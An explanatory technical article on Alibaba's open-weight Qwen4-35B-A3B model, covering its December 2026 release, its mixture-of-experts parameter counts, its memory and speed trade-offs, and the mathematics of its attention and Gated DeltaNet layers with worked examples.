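# Qwen4-35B-A3B, Alibaba's open-weight model with a million-token context

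## The release of 4 December 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Qwen4-35B-A3B is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It takes text, images and video as input and produces text. It can process up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it themselves. Models released this way are called open-weight. The term implies less than "open-source", because the developer may keep the training data and training code private.

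Alibaba put the weights on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, and on ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart. Qwen lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows free commercial use, as the company stressed in its announcement in 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. The announcement appeared at 10:29 a.m. in Beijing, when it was still 3 December in the United States, which probably explains why InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) gives the earlier date. Two days later, 박정환 (2026) found two editions in the Qwen4 collection on Hugging Face, as described in *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개*, a write-up on the Korean PyTorch forum. One stores the weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The other uses FP8, an 8-bit format, and takes up about half the space.

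TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model designed for coding, local deployment (running on the user's own computer or server) and long agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Users can switch reasoning off or set the reasoning effort, roughly how much the model writes out before it answers, to one of four levels. *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds more specific uses: analysing long documents, building a company's private knowledge base, and serving many online users at the same time. It also reports that a quantized version, which is somewhat less accurate because it stores each weight in fewer bits, runs on a single consumer graphics card. Alibaba also offers the model as a paid online service.

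### Tokens, weights and layers

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. If each word and the full stop make one token, the sentence *Maria was born in New York City.* becomes eight tokens, though real tokenizers often cut long or rare words into several pieces. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an earlier model in the same line, has room for 248,320 entries. The model also turns images and video into tokens, so a photograph of Manhattan would take up places in the same sequence as the words about Maria.

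The model then looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 2,048 numbers. These vectors are part of the weights, as are the much larger tables of numbers that the model applies to them afterwards. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections, most of them made as the model predicts the next token of existing text. The weights don't change after training, so if a user tells the model where Maria was born, it can use that fact only while the sentence remains in the text before it.

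A layer is one round of processing that takes in one vector per token and outputs an altered vector of the same length for each. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 40 layers, and each works in two stages. The first stage moves information between tokens, so that the vector for *City* can reflect that *New York* comes before it. The second stage processes each token separately in a mixture of experts. The layer holds 256 small networks, called experts, and picks eight of them for each token, while one further expert processes every token. After layer 40, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one entry, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

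### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the standard way to move information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information to look for in the rest of the text, the key represents the information a token can provide, and the value is the content it passes on. These descriptions are approximate, because training alone determines what the numbers encode.

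At token *i*, the layer compares the query *qᵢ* with the key *kⱼ* of each token *j* up to and including *i* itself. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The layer then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of *j* = exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ* / √*d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*qᵢ·kₘ* / √*d*) over all tokens *m* up to *i*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. The output at token *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share.

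Suppose the text about Maria continues with the question *Where was she born?* At the question mark, a layer might give shares of 0.3 each to *New*, *York* and *City* and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens. These figures are invented. The output would then consist mostly of the values of those three tokens, and later layers could build the answer from it. A real layer makes this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned tables. One head may link a pronoun to a name while another tracks grammatical structure.

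A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The keys and values of *New York City* therefore stay the same however much text follows, so the software can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. The software doesn't need to cache queries, because a layer uses a token's query only to produce that token's output.

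The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's documents, the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. If the first page of a long file gives Maria's birthplace and a question about it comes at the end, the model can use that page directly only if everything in between also fits in the window.

### Why long texts are costly

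With ordinary attention, the first token makes one comparison, the second makes two, and the *n*th makes *n*. A text of *n* tokens thus takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons in each head, or 36 for the eight tokens about Maria. For long texts the total is very close to *n*²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

The cache grows more slowly, in proportion to the length, but it occupies memory the whole time. For example, Qwen's published specification for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lists 40 layers, ten of which use ordinary attention. Each of the ten stores two keys and two values per token. Each key or value has 256 numbers, so each of these layers stores 4 × 256 = 1,024 numbers per token, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. The ten layers together need 20,480 bytes (20 KiB) per token.

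| Length of text in tokens | Comparisons per head | KV cache of the ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 160 KiB |
| 32,768 | 537 million | 640 MiB |
| 262,144 | 34 billion | 5 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 550 billion | 20 GiB |

The text in the last row is four times as long as in the row above, the cache is four times as large, and the number of comparisons is sixteen times as large. The model has 16 query heads in each of the ten layers, so the last row corresponds to about 88 trillion comparisons in total, each involving 256 multiplications.

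The comparisons mostly delay the start of an answer, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. The cache slows down the writing itself, because the graphics processor has to reread all the stored keys and values for each new token, 20 GiB of them at the full length. The cache also takes up memory that the weights need. If all 40 layers used ordinary attention with the same heads, the cache would reach 80 GiB, two and a half times what a high-end consumer card such as the RTX 5090 holds. None of this matters much for a short chat, where most of the computation is applying the weights to each token in turn, which grows only in proportion to the length.

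Qwen4-35B-A3B combines the two ways designers can address this problem. It replaces attention in some layers with an operation whose memory does not grow, and it restricts each token's attention to a selection of the earlier ones.

### Where the model stands in its line

Alibaba has released a model of this size and type three times in 2026. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February, with a native context of 262,144 tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed in April. Qwen (2026) called it "the first open-weight variant of Qwen3.6" and designed it for stability and practical coding. In August the team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight preview of the Qwen4 architecture with 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team said it was concerned about the cost of running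 models once agent jobs with very long contexts become the normal workload. On 16 November Alibaba released the flagship, Qwen4-Max, only as an online service and promised to release the smaller Qwen4 models openly. Qwen4-35B-A3B is the first of these.

The December release keeps much of the April model. It is in the same size class, with about 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, and has the same 40 layers. The 256 experts per layer date back to the February model, as does the basic pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers alternating with one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is the operation with a fixed-size memory, used in the 30 layers that the cache calculation above left out. The April model also had multi-token prediction, an added module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check; NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, a catalogue entry for that model, lists it.

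The changes lie elsewhere:

- Qwen Sparse Attention takes the place of ordinary attention in every fourth layer. It selects at most about 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to read.
- An n-gram table of about 20 billion parameters lets short token sequences look up learned vectors. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, uses *New York City* as his example: at *City*, the model fetches vectors both for *York City* and for the full name.
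- A gated residual carries information from layer to layer in four parallel branches.
- The native context is exactly four times as long, at 1,048,576 tokens.

"Native" in the last item means that the new model handles its million-token context without special adjustment. Users could already stretch the April model to about 1.01 million tokens with YaRN, a technique that rescales the signals a model uses to track word order.

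### What Qwen claims for it

In the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, Qwen claims three improvements. 박정환 and the Japanese news site らぼまる both list them and mark them as the developer's own claims. らぼまる quotes the English wording in *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026).

The architectural claim is that mixing linear attention (the Gated DeltaNet layers) with sparse attention makes the model fast on long texts and keeps its cache small, so it can support a million tokens natively. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but some of the benefit was already present in the older models. They had three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, which alone cuts the cache to a quarter of what 40 attention layers would need. Qwen4 adds sparse selection in the remaining ten layers, and the gain over Qwen3.6 has to come largely from that change.

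Qwen also reports "substantial progress" on long-running tasks, which it attributes to closer attention in training to how knowledge workers work. It claims better results in coding visual products such as websites, 3D models and games. The model's design offers no evidence for or against these claims, and Qwen's own benchmark scores give them mixed support. The new model scores higher than the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on half of the tests and lower on the other half.

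Qwen's remaining claim is that the model needs fewer rounds of interaction per task and reasons more briefly at every level of effort. If so, each finished task would cost users less even at the same price per token. The saving could be considerable on long agent tasks, since each round adds to the text that the model must process in the next. Checking the claim would require running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the new model on the same tasks and counting the tokens each uses on those it completes.

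## What the figures 35B and A3B count

The name Qwen4-35B-A3B contains two counts of parameters (also called weights). "35B" refers to the roughly 35 billion parameters in the main model, and "A3B" to the roughly 3 billion active parameters, which the model uses to process any one token. The difference between them comes almost entirely from the mixture of experts, the stage of each layer that processes tokens separately. Neither count includes the n-gram table or the multi-token prediction module, which together add about 22 billion parameters to the download.

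### How a layer picks its experts

Each token reaches the router as a vector *x* of 2,048 numbers. The router is a small learned table with one row *rₑ*, also of 2,048 numbers, for each of the 256 experts. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, a diagram of the April model, shows the next steps. Qwen4 has the same number of experts, and they are the same size, so its router probably works the same way.

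The layer takes the dot product of *x* with every row of the router and converts the 256 scores into shares that add up to 1, much as attention does:

*pₑ* = exp(*rₑ·x*) ÷ the sum of exp(*rₘ·x*) over all 256 experts *m*

It keeps the eight experts with the largest shares and rescales those shares so that they add up to 1 again. With *T* as the set of eight, the weight of each is:

*wₑ* = *pₑ* ÷ the sum of *pₘ* over the experts *m* in *T*

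The eight experts and the shared expert, which processes every token, each turn *x* into a new vector of 2,048 numbers. The layer weights these vectors and adds them:

output = the sum of *wₑEₑ(x)* over the experts *e* in *T*, plus *gS(x)*

Here *Eₑ(x)* is the result from expert *e*, *S(x)* is the result from the shared expert, and *g* is a single number, also computed from *x*, that sets how much the shared expert contributes.

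If the eight largest shares for the token *City* in the sentence about Maria add up to 0.40, an expert with a share of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. The other 248 experts are not used for this token in this layer. The next layer has its own router, which picks eight of that layer's own 256 experts. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick eight experts out of 256, so two tokens rarely get the same eight in every layer.

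Despite the name, developers don't assign each expert a subject such as law or chemistry. They train the routers and experts together, and the resulting division of work need not match any human category. The shared expert can learn what is useful for nearly every token, so the other experts don't each have to learn it separately.

A small error in a router can send a token to a different expert, whereas rounding an expert's numbers changes its output only slightly. FriendliAI's *How this was quantized* describes a version of the April model that stores its routed experts in 8 bits per number and leaves the routers at 16. Shrinking the routers would have saved only about 40 megabytes.

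### Counting to 35 billion

An expert consists of three tables of numbers. Each of the first two turns the 2,048 numbers of *x* into 512. The expert passes one of these lists through a fixed function, multiplies the result by the other list, entry by entry, and uses the third table to turn the product back into 2,048 numbers. It therefore holds 3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3,145,728 parameters.

Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Together, these 10,280 experts contain about 32.3 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 360 in all, with about 1.13 billion parameters. Experts make up over nine tenths of the main model's parameters but well under half of the active parameters.

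The April model is similar enough to give a good estimate of the rest. FriendliAI lists the storage size of that model's attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, and dividing by two bytes per parameter gives their parameter count. The vocabulary of 248,320 entries adds two tables, one that holds each token's starting vector and one used to score every possible next token.

| Part of the April model | Stored, in billions | Used per token, in billions |
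|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 32.21 | 1.01 |
| Shared experts | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Attention layers | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Starting vectors | 0.51 | one row |
| Next-token scores | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Total | 34.66 | 2.95 |

Both totals round to the figures in the model's name. The 30 Gated DeltaNet layers hold 3% of the stored parameters but account for as much of each token's computation as all the routed experts that token uses.

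### Active parameters: 3 billion or 3.8 billion

The two published counts of Qwen4's active parameters differ. Qwen's model card lists 3 billion, while *Welcome Qwen 4*, the launch post on Hugging Face (merve and Yakefu, 2026), gives about 3.8 billion. The latter would normally round to 4 billion, so "A3B" looks like a size label carried over from the spring models.

The 0.85 billion difference between 3.8 billion and the April total of 2.95 billion probably has two sources. Qwen4 has parts that the April model lacked, including the gated residual and the component of Qwen Sparse Attention that selects earlier tokens. The larger count may also include the whole table of starting vectors, although each token uses only one row. Including the table would bring the April total to about 3.45 billion, leaving 0.35 billion for the new parts. Adding 0.35 billion to the stored total gives 35.0 billion,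 which matches the name. This match gives the explanation some support, but the calculation relies on the April model's dimensions and a guess about how Hugging Face counted.

Speed measurements also suggest that Qwen4 has more active parameters than Qwen3.6, the April model. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, InsiderLLM found that Qwen4 generated 126.6 tokens per second and Qwen3.6 generated 173.2 with the same settings. Qwen4 thus generated tokens at 0.73 times the speed of Qwen3.6, and it processed prompts at 0.78 times the speed. The ratio of Qwen3.6's active count to Qwen4's, 2.95 to 3.8, is also 0.78. Some of the slowdown could instead come from software that had supported the new architecture for only a day.

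### Stored parameters: 35, 55, 56 or 57 billion

The published totals differ mainly because they include different parts of the model. The main model has about 35 billion parameters, the n-gram table 20.5 billion and the multi-token prediction module 2 billion. Kellogg adds only the table to the main model and gets "about 55B". Qwen's Hugging Face repository page shows 57 billion, which 박정환 explains as the sum of all three parts.

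The size of the released files supports the higher figure. 박정환 reports 106 GiB for the 16-bit edition, which is 56.9 billion parameters at two bytes each. The three listed parts add up to 57.5 billion, but each is rounded, so a difference of this size is not surprising.

Unsloth's repository of quantized versions, *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, lists 56 billion parameters, probably because the count leaves out the vision component, which turns images into tokens. According to Unsloth's guide, the two files of each version contain the main model, the prediction module and the n-gram table, and users need to leave extra memory for the vision component. If that component has a little over 0.4 billion parameters, leaving it out would lower the total from 56.9 billion to just under 56.5 billion, which rounds to 56 billion.

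Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, also gives 56 billion, but attributes the 20.5 billion to the n-gram table and the prediction module together. This conflicts with Qwen's own list, which counts the module separately.

Qwen's earlier models had a smaller gap of the same kind. The repository page for the February model, named 35B, shows 36 billion parameters. FriendliAI's count of quantized tables implies that the April model's prediction module has its own full set of 256 experts, about 0.8 billion parameters. If the February model's module is the same size, it and the vision component would account for the difference. Qwen4's n-gram table widens the gap so much that estimating disk space from the name gives an error of more than half.

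### Does it cost as little as a 3B model?

A dense model uses all its main parameters for every token, so a single number indicates both its size and how much computation it does per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs a separate number for each. People often say such models need as few resources to run as a small dense model and perform like a much larger one, but "resources" can mean arithmetic, memory or the time spent moving parameters from memory to the processor.

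Each active parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 3.8 billion active parameters in Qwen4-35B-A3B require about 7.6 billion operations per token. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from the previous generation, needs about 54 billion, or about seven times as many. Neither figure includes the operations used to compare tokens in attention.

Qwen4's main model takes up about 70 GB of memory at 16 bits per number, while a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters takes up 7.6 GB. The software can't discard the experts that a token doesn't use, because the next token may be routed to them. It also can't load the right experts well in advance, because each layer's router selects them only after the token's vector has passed through all the earlier layers.

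Experts that don't fit on the graphics card can be kept in the computer's main memory, but this slows generation. In InsiderLLM's test of a 4-bit version on the RTX 3090, moving all the experts to main memory cut the model's use of the card's memory from 22.3 GiB to 3.5 GiB, close to what a buyer would expect from the small-model comparison. Generation fell from 126.6 to 41.6 tokens per second.

The n-gram table is much easier to keep elsewhere. The tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, so the software can start fetching those rows early, and they total only 4 KiB per token. The routed experts for one token take up about 2 GB at the same precision, half a million times as much. When InsiderLLM read the table from a solid-state drive instead of main memory, generation slowed by about 2%. The main model's 35 billion parameters and the table's 20.5 billion therefore have different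 storage requirements.

A program can also divide the experts between the graphics card and slower memory. Strata, described in *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, 2026), keeps the most frequently used experts on the card. Ziadé found that reading experts directly from a solid-state drive came within 6% of Strata's generation speed. Such methods let a model run on a machine that otherwise couldn't hold it, but every expert must still be stored in memory or on the drive.

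### Many users at once

The comparison with a small model is less accurate when a server handles many requests together. To generate one token, a graphics processor must read all the active parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that each reading of the parameters serves the whole batch. A dense model benefits fully because every request uses the same parameters. In a mixture of experts, different requests use different experts, so each parameter read serves fewer requests.

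If each token chose its eight experts at random, a batch of *B* tokens would use on average 256 × (1 − (248/256)ᴮ) routed experts in each layer:

| Tokens in the batch | Routed experts used per layer | Expert parameters read, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 57 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 222 | 28.1 |
| 512 | 256 | 32.3 |

The last column includes the shared experts. Real routing is less even because tokens from similar texts tend to use the same experts, so the true numbers for small batches are somewhat lower. Still, with 64 requests the processor reads most of the main model at every step. Including the other active parameters, it reads about 31 billion, compared with 27 billion for the dense Qwen3.8-27B with the same batch. At this batch size, Qwen4-35B-A3B still needs less arithmetic than the dense model but no longer has less memory traffic.

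Measurements on an H200, a data-centre processor from NVIDIA, are consistent with the calculation above. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the Hugging Face post, gives about 330 tokens per second for one request and a total of about 2,660 for 64 at once. Sixty-four times as many requests therefore produced about eight times the output, and each user got about 42 tokens per second. In the calculation, the processor reads eight times as many parameters for 64 requests as for one, which would also limit the gain to about eight times. The close match is partly luck, because the test used multi-token prediction, which makes even a single request process several tokens at a time, and because a server also spends time on work other than reading parameters.

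Very large services can recover much of the saving. On average, each routed expert receives one token in 32, so a batch has to be 32 times as large as a dense model's before each expert processes as many tokens as the dense model would. A provider with thousands of simultaneous requests can fill batches that large, but a company running the model for a few dozen employees will read most of the experts from memory and use each for only a few tokens.

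Long prompts have a similar effect even with one user, because the model processes hundreds of prompt tokens together, and between them they use nearly all the experts. In InsiderLLM's test, moving the experts to main memory made prompt processing more than seven times slower and generation three times slower.

### Does it perform like a larger one?

The best evidence for this half of the claim is the comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) gives scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that combines many tests into one index. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 at its highest reasoning effort, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20. The new model also scored higher in ten of the twelve tests that Qwen published, while using about a seventh of the arithmetic per token.

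But the two models differ in much more than their use of experts. Qwen4 is a generation newer, has the n-gram table and was presumably trained on better data. Isolating the effect of the experts would require training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data with the same methods. Size still matters somewhat between models with the same architecture. 박정환 reports that the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 28.5 on the index, compared with 24.7 for Qwen4-35B-A3B.

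The scores also don't show how much a model writes before it answers. Each token of reasoning takes the same 7.6 billion operations, and a model with few active parameters can compensate by reasoning at length. Each answer then takes much more compute, even though each token takes little.

Additional experts plausibly help more with knowledge than with reasoning. They provide room for facts that few tokens need, but each token still passes through 40 layers and uses the same amount of computation. An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek offers indirect support. DeepSeek trained a model with Engram, a lookup table similar to Qwen's, and then switched the table off. According to Kellogg, the model lost 56–71% of its score on tests of factual recall and only 7–19% on reading comprehension. Algorithmic reasoning fell by 33–64%, however, so the table had supplied more than isolated facts.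 The model had also learned to depend on the table, and one trained without it might have done better. The experiment can't show whether extra experts help knowledge and reasoning in the same proportions.

Qwen4 uses only a small part of its stored weights for each token, whereas Inkling 2 Mini, a competitor of similar size, uses some of its weights more than once. Kellogg explains that Inkling stores 24 layers but runs the middle twelve three times, so each token passes through 48. Inkling scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below Qwen4 and level with the dense 27B model, but the models were trained differently, so the scores are a weak test of the two designs.

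## Gated DeltaNet layers and their fixed-size memory

Thirty of the 40 layers in Qwen4-35B-A3B are Gated DeltaNet layers, three in each block of four. Each keeps a set of matrices, called its state, instead of a KV cache. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes. At every token, the layer updates the state and then reads from it.

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced the design, which combines two earlier ways of managing such a state. Alibaba has used it alongside attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS (2026), which develops SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

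### Linear attention and its interference

Ordinary attention applies an exponential to each query-key score separately, so the layer has to keep all the keys. Linear attention drops the exponential and the division that follows it. The bare dot product of key and query becomes the weight of each value, and the output at token *t* is:

*oₜ* = the sum of *vⱼ*(*kⱼ·qₜ*) over all tokens *j* up to *t*

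Multiplying in a different order gives the same result:

*oₜ* = *Sₜqₜ*, where *Sₜ* = the sum of *vⱼkⱼ*ᵀ over all tokens *j* up to *t*

The product *vⱼkⱼ*ᵀ is a grid, or matrix, with one row for each number in the value and one column for each number in the key. Each entry is the product of the two numbers that meet there. To read from *Sₜ*, the layer takes the dot product of each row with the query. It no longer needs the separate keys and values, only their running sum:

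*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ

The drawback is that the entries interfere with one another. Suppose that all keys have length 1 and that a query matches the earlier key *kᵢ* exactly. The layer then reads:

*Sₜkᵢ* = *vᵢ* + the sum of *vⱼ*(*kⱼ·kᵢ*) over all the other tokens *j*

The first term is the value the layer needs. The rest is noise, which is certain to be zero only if every other key is perpendicular to *kᵢ*. Each key has 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and collisions are unavoidable in longer texts. If the keys pointed in random directions, the noise would typically be as large as the needed value after 128 tokens and about 90 times as large after a million. Training can make the keys less random, but a running sum cannot remove an old entry.

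### Writing only the correction

The delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, reduces this problem. Before it writes, the layer looks up what the state already returns for the new key, which is *Sₜ₋₁kₜ*. It subtracts this from the new value and writes a fraction *βₜ* of the difference:

*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *βₜ*(*vₜ* − *Sₜ₋₁kₜ*)*kₜ*ᵀ

If the layer reads the same key back immediately, it gets (1 − *βₜ*) times the old value plus *βₜ* times the new one. A *βₜ* of 1 replaces the old value completely, and a *βₜ* of 0 leaves it alone. Values stored under perpendicular keys do not change. Collecting the terms that contain *Sₜ₋₁* gives the usual form:

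*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁*(*I* − *βₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ) + *βₜvₜkₜ*ᵀ

The same formula describes one training step that reduces the squared error between *Skₜ* and *vₜ*, with *βₜ* as the step size. The state is thus a little like a tiny model that the layer trains while it processes the text, though Qwen4's own weights stay fixed.

DeltaNet, a design with only the delta rule, changes one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear its state when the text moves to another subject. Mamba2, a different linear design, shrinks the whole state by a factor at each token but cannot single out one entry for replacement. Yang and colleagues put the two together:

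*Sₜ* = *αₜSₜ₋₁*(*I* − *βₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ) + *βₜvₜkₜ*ᵀ, with output *oₜ* = *Sₜqₜ*

- *Sₜ* is the state after token *t*, and *Sₜ₋₁* is the state before it.
- *kₜ*, *vₜ* and *qₜ* are the token's key, value and query, written as columns of numbers. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row.
- *αₜ* is the decay gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state remains.
- *βₜ* is the write strength, also between 0 and 1.
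- *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it changes nothing.

An entry that no later token overwrites still shrinks by a factor of *αₜ* with each new token. With a constant *αₜ* of 0.99, half of the entry is left after 69 tokens, and with 0.9999, half is left after about 6,900. Keeping half of an entry across the full million tokens would require an average *αₜ* of about 0.9999993.

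### A fact stored, overwritten and read back

This example uses invented numbers and a state with two rows and two columns. The key (1, 0) represents Maria's home and (0, 1) her job. The value (4, 2) represents New York, (2, 5) nurse and (1, 3) Boston. The example also rounds gates close to 1 up to 1.

| Text | *αₜ* | *βₜ* | State, row by row | Home reads | Job reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria lives in New York. | 1 | 1 | (4, 0), (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
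| She works as a nurse. | 1 | 1 | (4, 2), (2, 5) | (4, 2) | (2, 5) |
| She has moved to Boston. | 0.9 | 1 | (1, 1.8), (3, 4.5) | (1, 3) | (1.8, 4.5) |

In the last step, the decay first shrinks the state to (3.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 4.5). The home key now returns (3.6, 1.8), so the correction is (1, 3) − (3.6, 1.8) = (−2.6, 1.2). The layer adds this to the first column, and the home key then returns Boston exactly. The job vector is a tenth shorter but keeps its direction. Plain linear attention would have added Boston to New York and returned (5, 5), which matches neither city. With a *βₜ* of 0.5, the layer would have returned (2.3, 2.4), halfway between the decayed New York vector and Boston.

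### What surrounds the formula

The Qwen team describes its version of Gated DeltaNet in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the preview of the Qwen4 design. Learned tables turn each token's vector *xₜ* into an initial query, key and value. A short convolution then blends each of these with those of the tokens just before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, reports that the convolution spans four tokens in Qwen3.5. In *New York City*, the key at *City* can therefore reflect *New York* before the layer uses the state. Attention layers usually get word order by rotating queries and keys according to their position. A Gated DeltaNet layer never compares a query with separate keys, so the convolution supplies the local order instead.

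The layer next scales every query and key to length 1, which keeps the state from growing out of control. If a key had length 2 and *βₜ* were 1, the factor *I* − *βₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ would multiply whatever the state held under that key by 1 − 4 = −3, so each repeat of the key would triple the entry's size. With length 1, the multiplier is 1 − *βₜ*, which lies between 0 and 1.

Each head computes its own two gates from *xₜ*:

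*βₜ* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b·xₜ*))

*αₜ* = exp(−exp(*A*) × ln(1 + exp(*a·xₜ* + *c*)))

Training sets the lists *a* and *b* and the single numbers *A* and *c*, so the model can learn to use, for example, a low *αₜ* where a new document begins and a *βₜ* near 0 for a filler word. After the read, the layer rescales the output to a standard size and applies another gate to it. Yang and colleagues used the SiLU function for this gate. The Qwen team replaced SiLU with a sigmoid, the function in the formula for *βₜ*, and found consistent improvements.

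As written, the formula processes one token at a time, which would leave most of a graphics processor idle during a long prompt. But the gates depend only on *xₜ*, not on the state, so the layer can compute them for many tokens at once. Yang and colleagues' algorithm cuts the text into chunks, processes the tokens in each chunk together with large matrix multiplications, and passes only the state to the next chunk. The total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

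### The size of the state

Qwen lists 32 value heads and 16 query-and-key heads for each Gated DeltaNet layer in the February and April models, all with 128 numbers per vector. Two value heads share each query and key, but every value head has its own state. The calculation below assumes that Qwen4 kept these counts. This is likely, because 박정환 lists the same vector length of 2,048 and the same ten blocks of layers for the new model.

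Each head's state holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. The 32 heads of a layer hold 524,288, and the 30 layers together hold 15,728,640, which take up 30 MiB at 16 bits per number or 60 MiB at 32 bits. SGLang uses 32 bits by default for Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and offers 16 bits to save memory at some loss of accuracy. The extra precision helps because the layer overwrites the same numbers at every token, and rounding errors can build up. The convolution also needs the inputs from the previous three tokens, which add a megabyte or two.

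If the same 30 layers used ordinary attention with the heads described earlier, each would store 2 KiB per token:

| Tokens processed | State of 30 Gated DeltaNet layers | KV cache of 30 attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 MiB | 60 KiB |
| 1,024 | 60 MiB | 60 MiB |
| 32,768 | 60 MiB | 1.9 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 60 MiB | 60 GiB |

The fixed state saves memory only for texts longer than about a thousand tokens. The amount of computation per token is also constant. For each token, the layers pass over the state four times, to shrink it, look up the old value, write the correction and read the output. This takes about 63 million multiplications in all, less than 2% of what the model's active parameters require.

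The state is also harder to reuse between requests than a KV cache. If two requests begin with the same 1,000 tokens and then differ, the software can keep the first 1,000 cache entries and discard the rest. But a Gated DeltaNet layer overwrites its state in place, so the software cannot undo the later tokens, as PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) describes. The software has to save copies of the state at useful points or process the text again. For a model with Gated DeltaNet in two-thirds of its layers, SGLang sets aside up to five state slots per request and warns operators that the states, rather than the KV cache, usually limit how many requests a server can handle at once. Five copies of a 60 MiB state take 300 MiB per request, or about 19 GiB for 64 requests.

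### What a fixed memory cannot do

The two-dimensional example already has two perpendicular keys, the most it can hold. Suppose the text now says where Paul lives, and the layer stores the value (5, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8), with both gates at 1. The delta rule makes Paul's key return (5, 0), but the correction also changes the other two entries, because their keys aren't perpendicular to his. The key for Maria's home now returns (2.78, −0.24) instead of (1, 3), and the key for her job returns (4.17, 0.18) instead of (1.8, 4.5).

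Each of Qwen4's heads has 128 dimensions instead of two, and the heads can store different things, so the real limit is much higher. The 30 layers' state holds about 250 million bits at 16 bits per number, which is more than enough to list a million tokens from a vocabulary of 248,320, since that takes about 19 million bits. The difficulty is retrieving one exact item when the keys overlap. The layer also has to select what to store before the question arrives. If page 3 of a contract gives an account number and the question about it comes on page 900, a Gated DeltaNet layer can help only if it stored that number and 897 pages of later text did not degrade it, whereas an attention layer still has the keys and values of page 3.

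Yang and colleagues tested this with models of 1.3 billion parameters, which they trained on the same 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4K (about 4,000) tokens. They hid an item in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. The results for texts of 4K tokens were:

| Hidden item | DeltaNet (delta rule only) | Mamba2 (decay only) | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
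| Number in real essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random identifier in real essays | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

When the filler is repetitive, the state has little to store besides the answer, so decay only does harm. In real essays, a model without decay fills its state with text irrelevant to the question. Gated DeltaNet does well with both kinds of text but still fails on most long identifiers, which contain far more detail than a short number. At 8K tokens, twice the training length, its score on numbers in essays fell to 29.6%.

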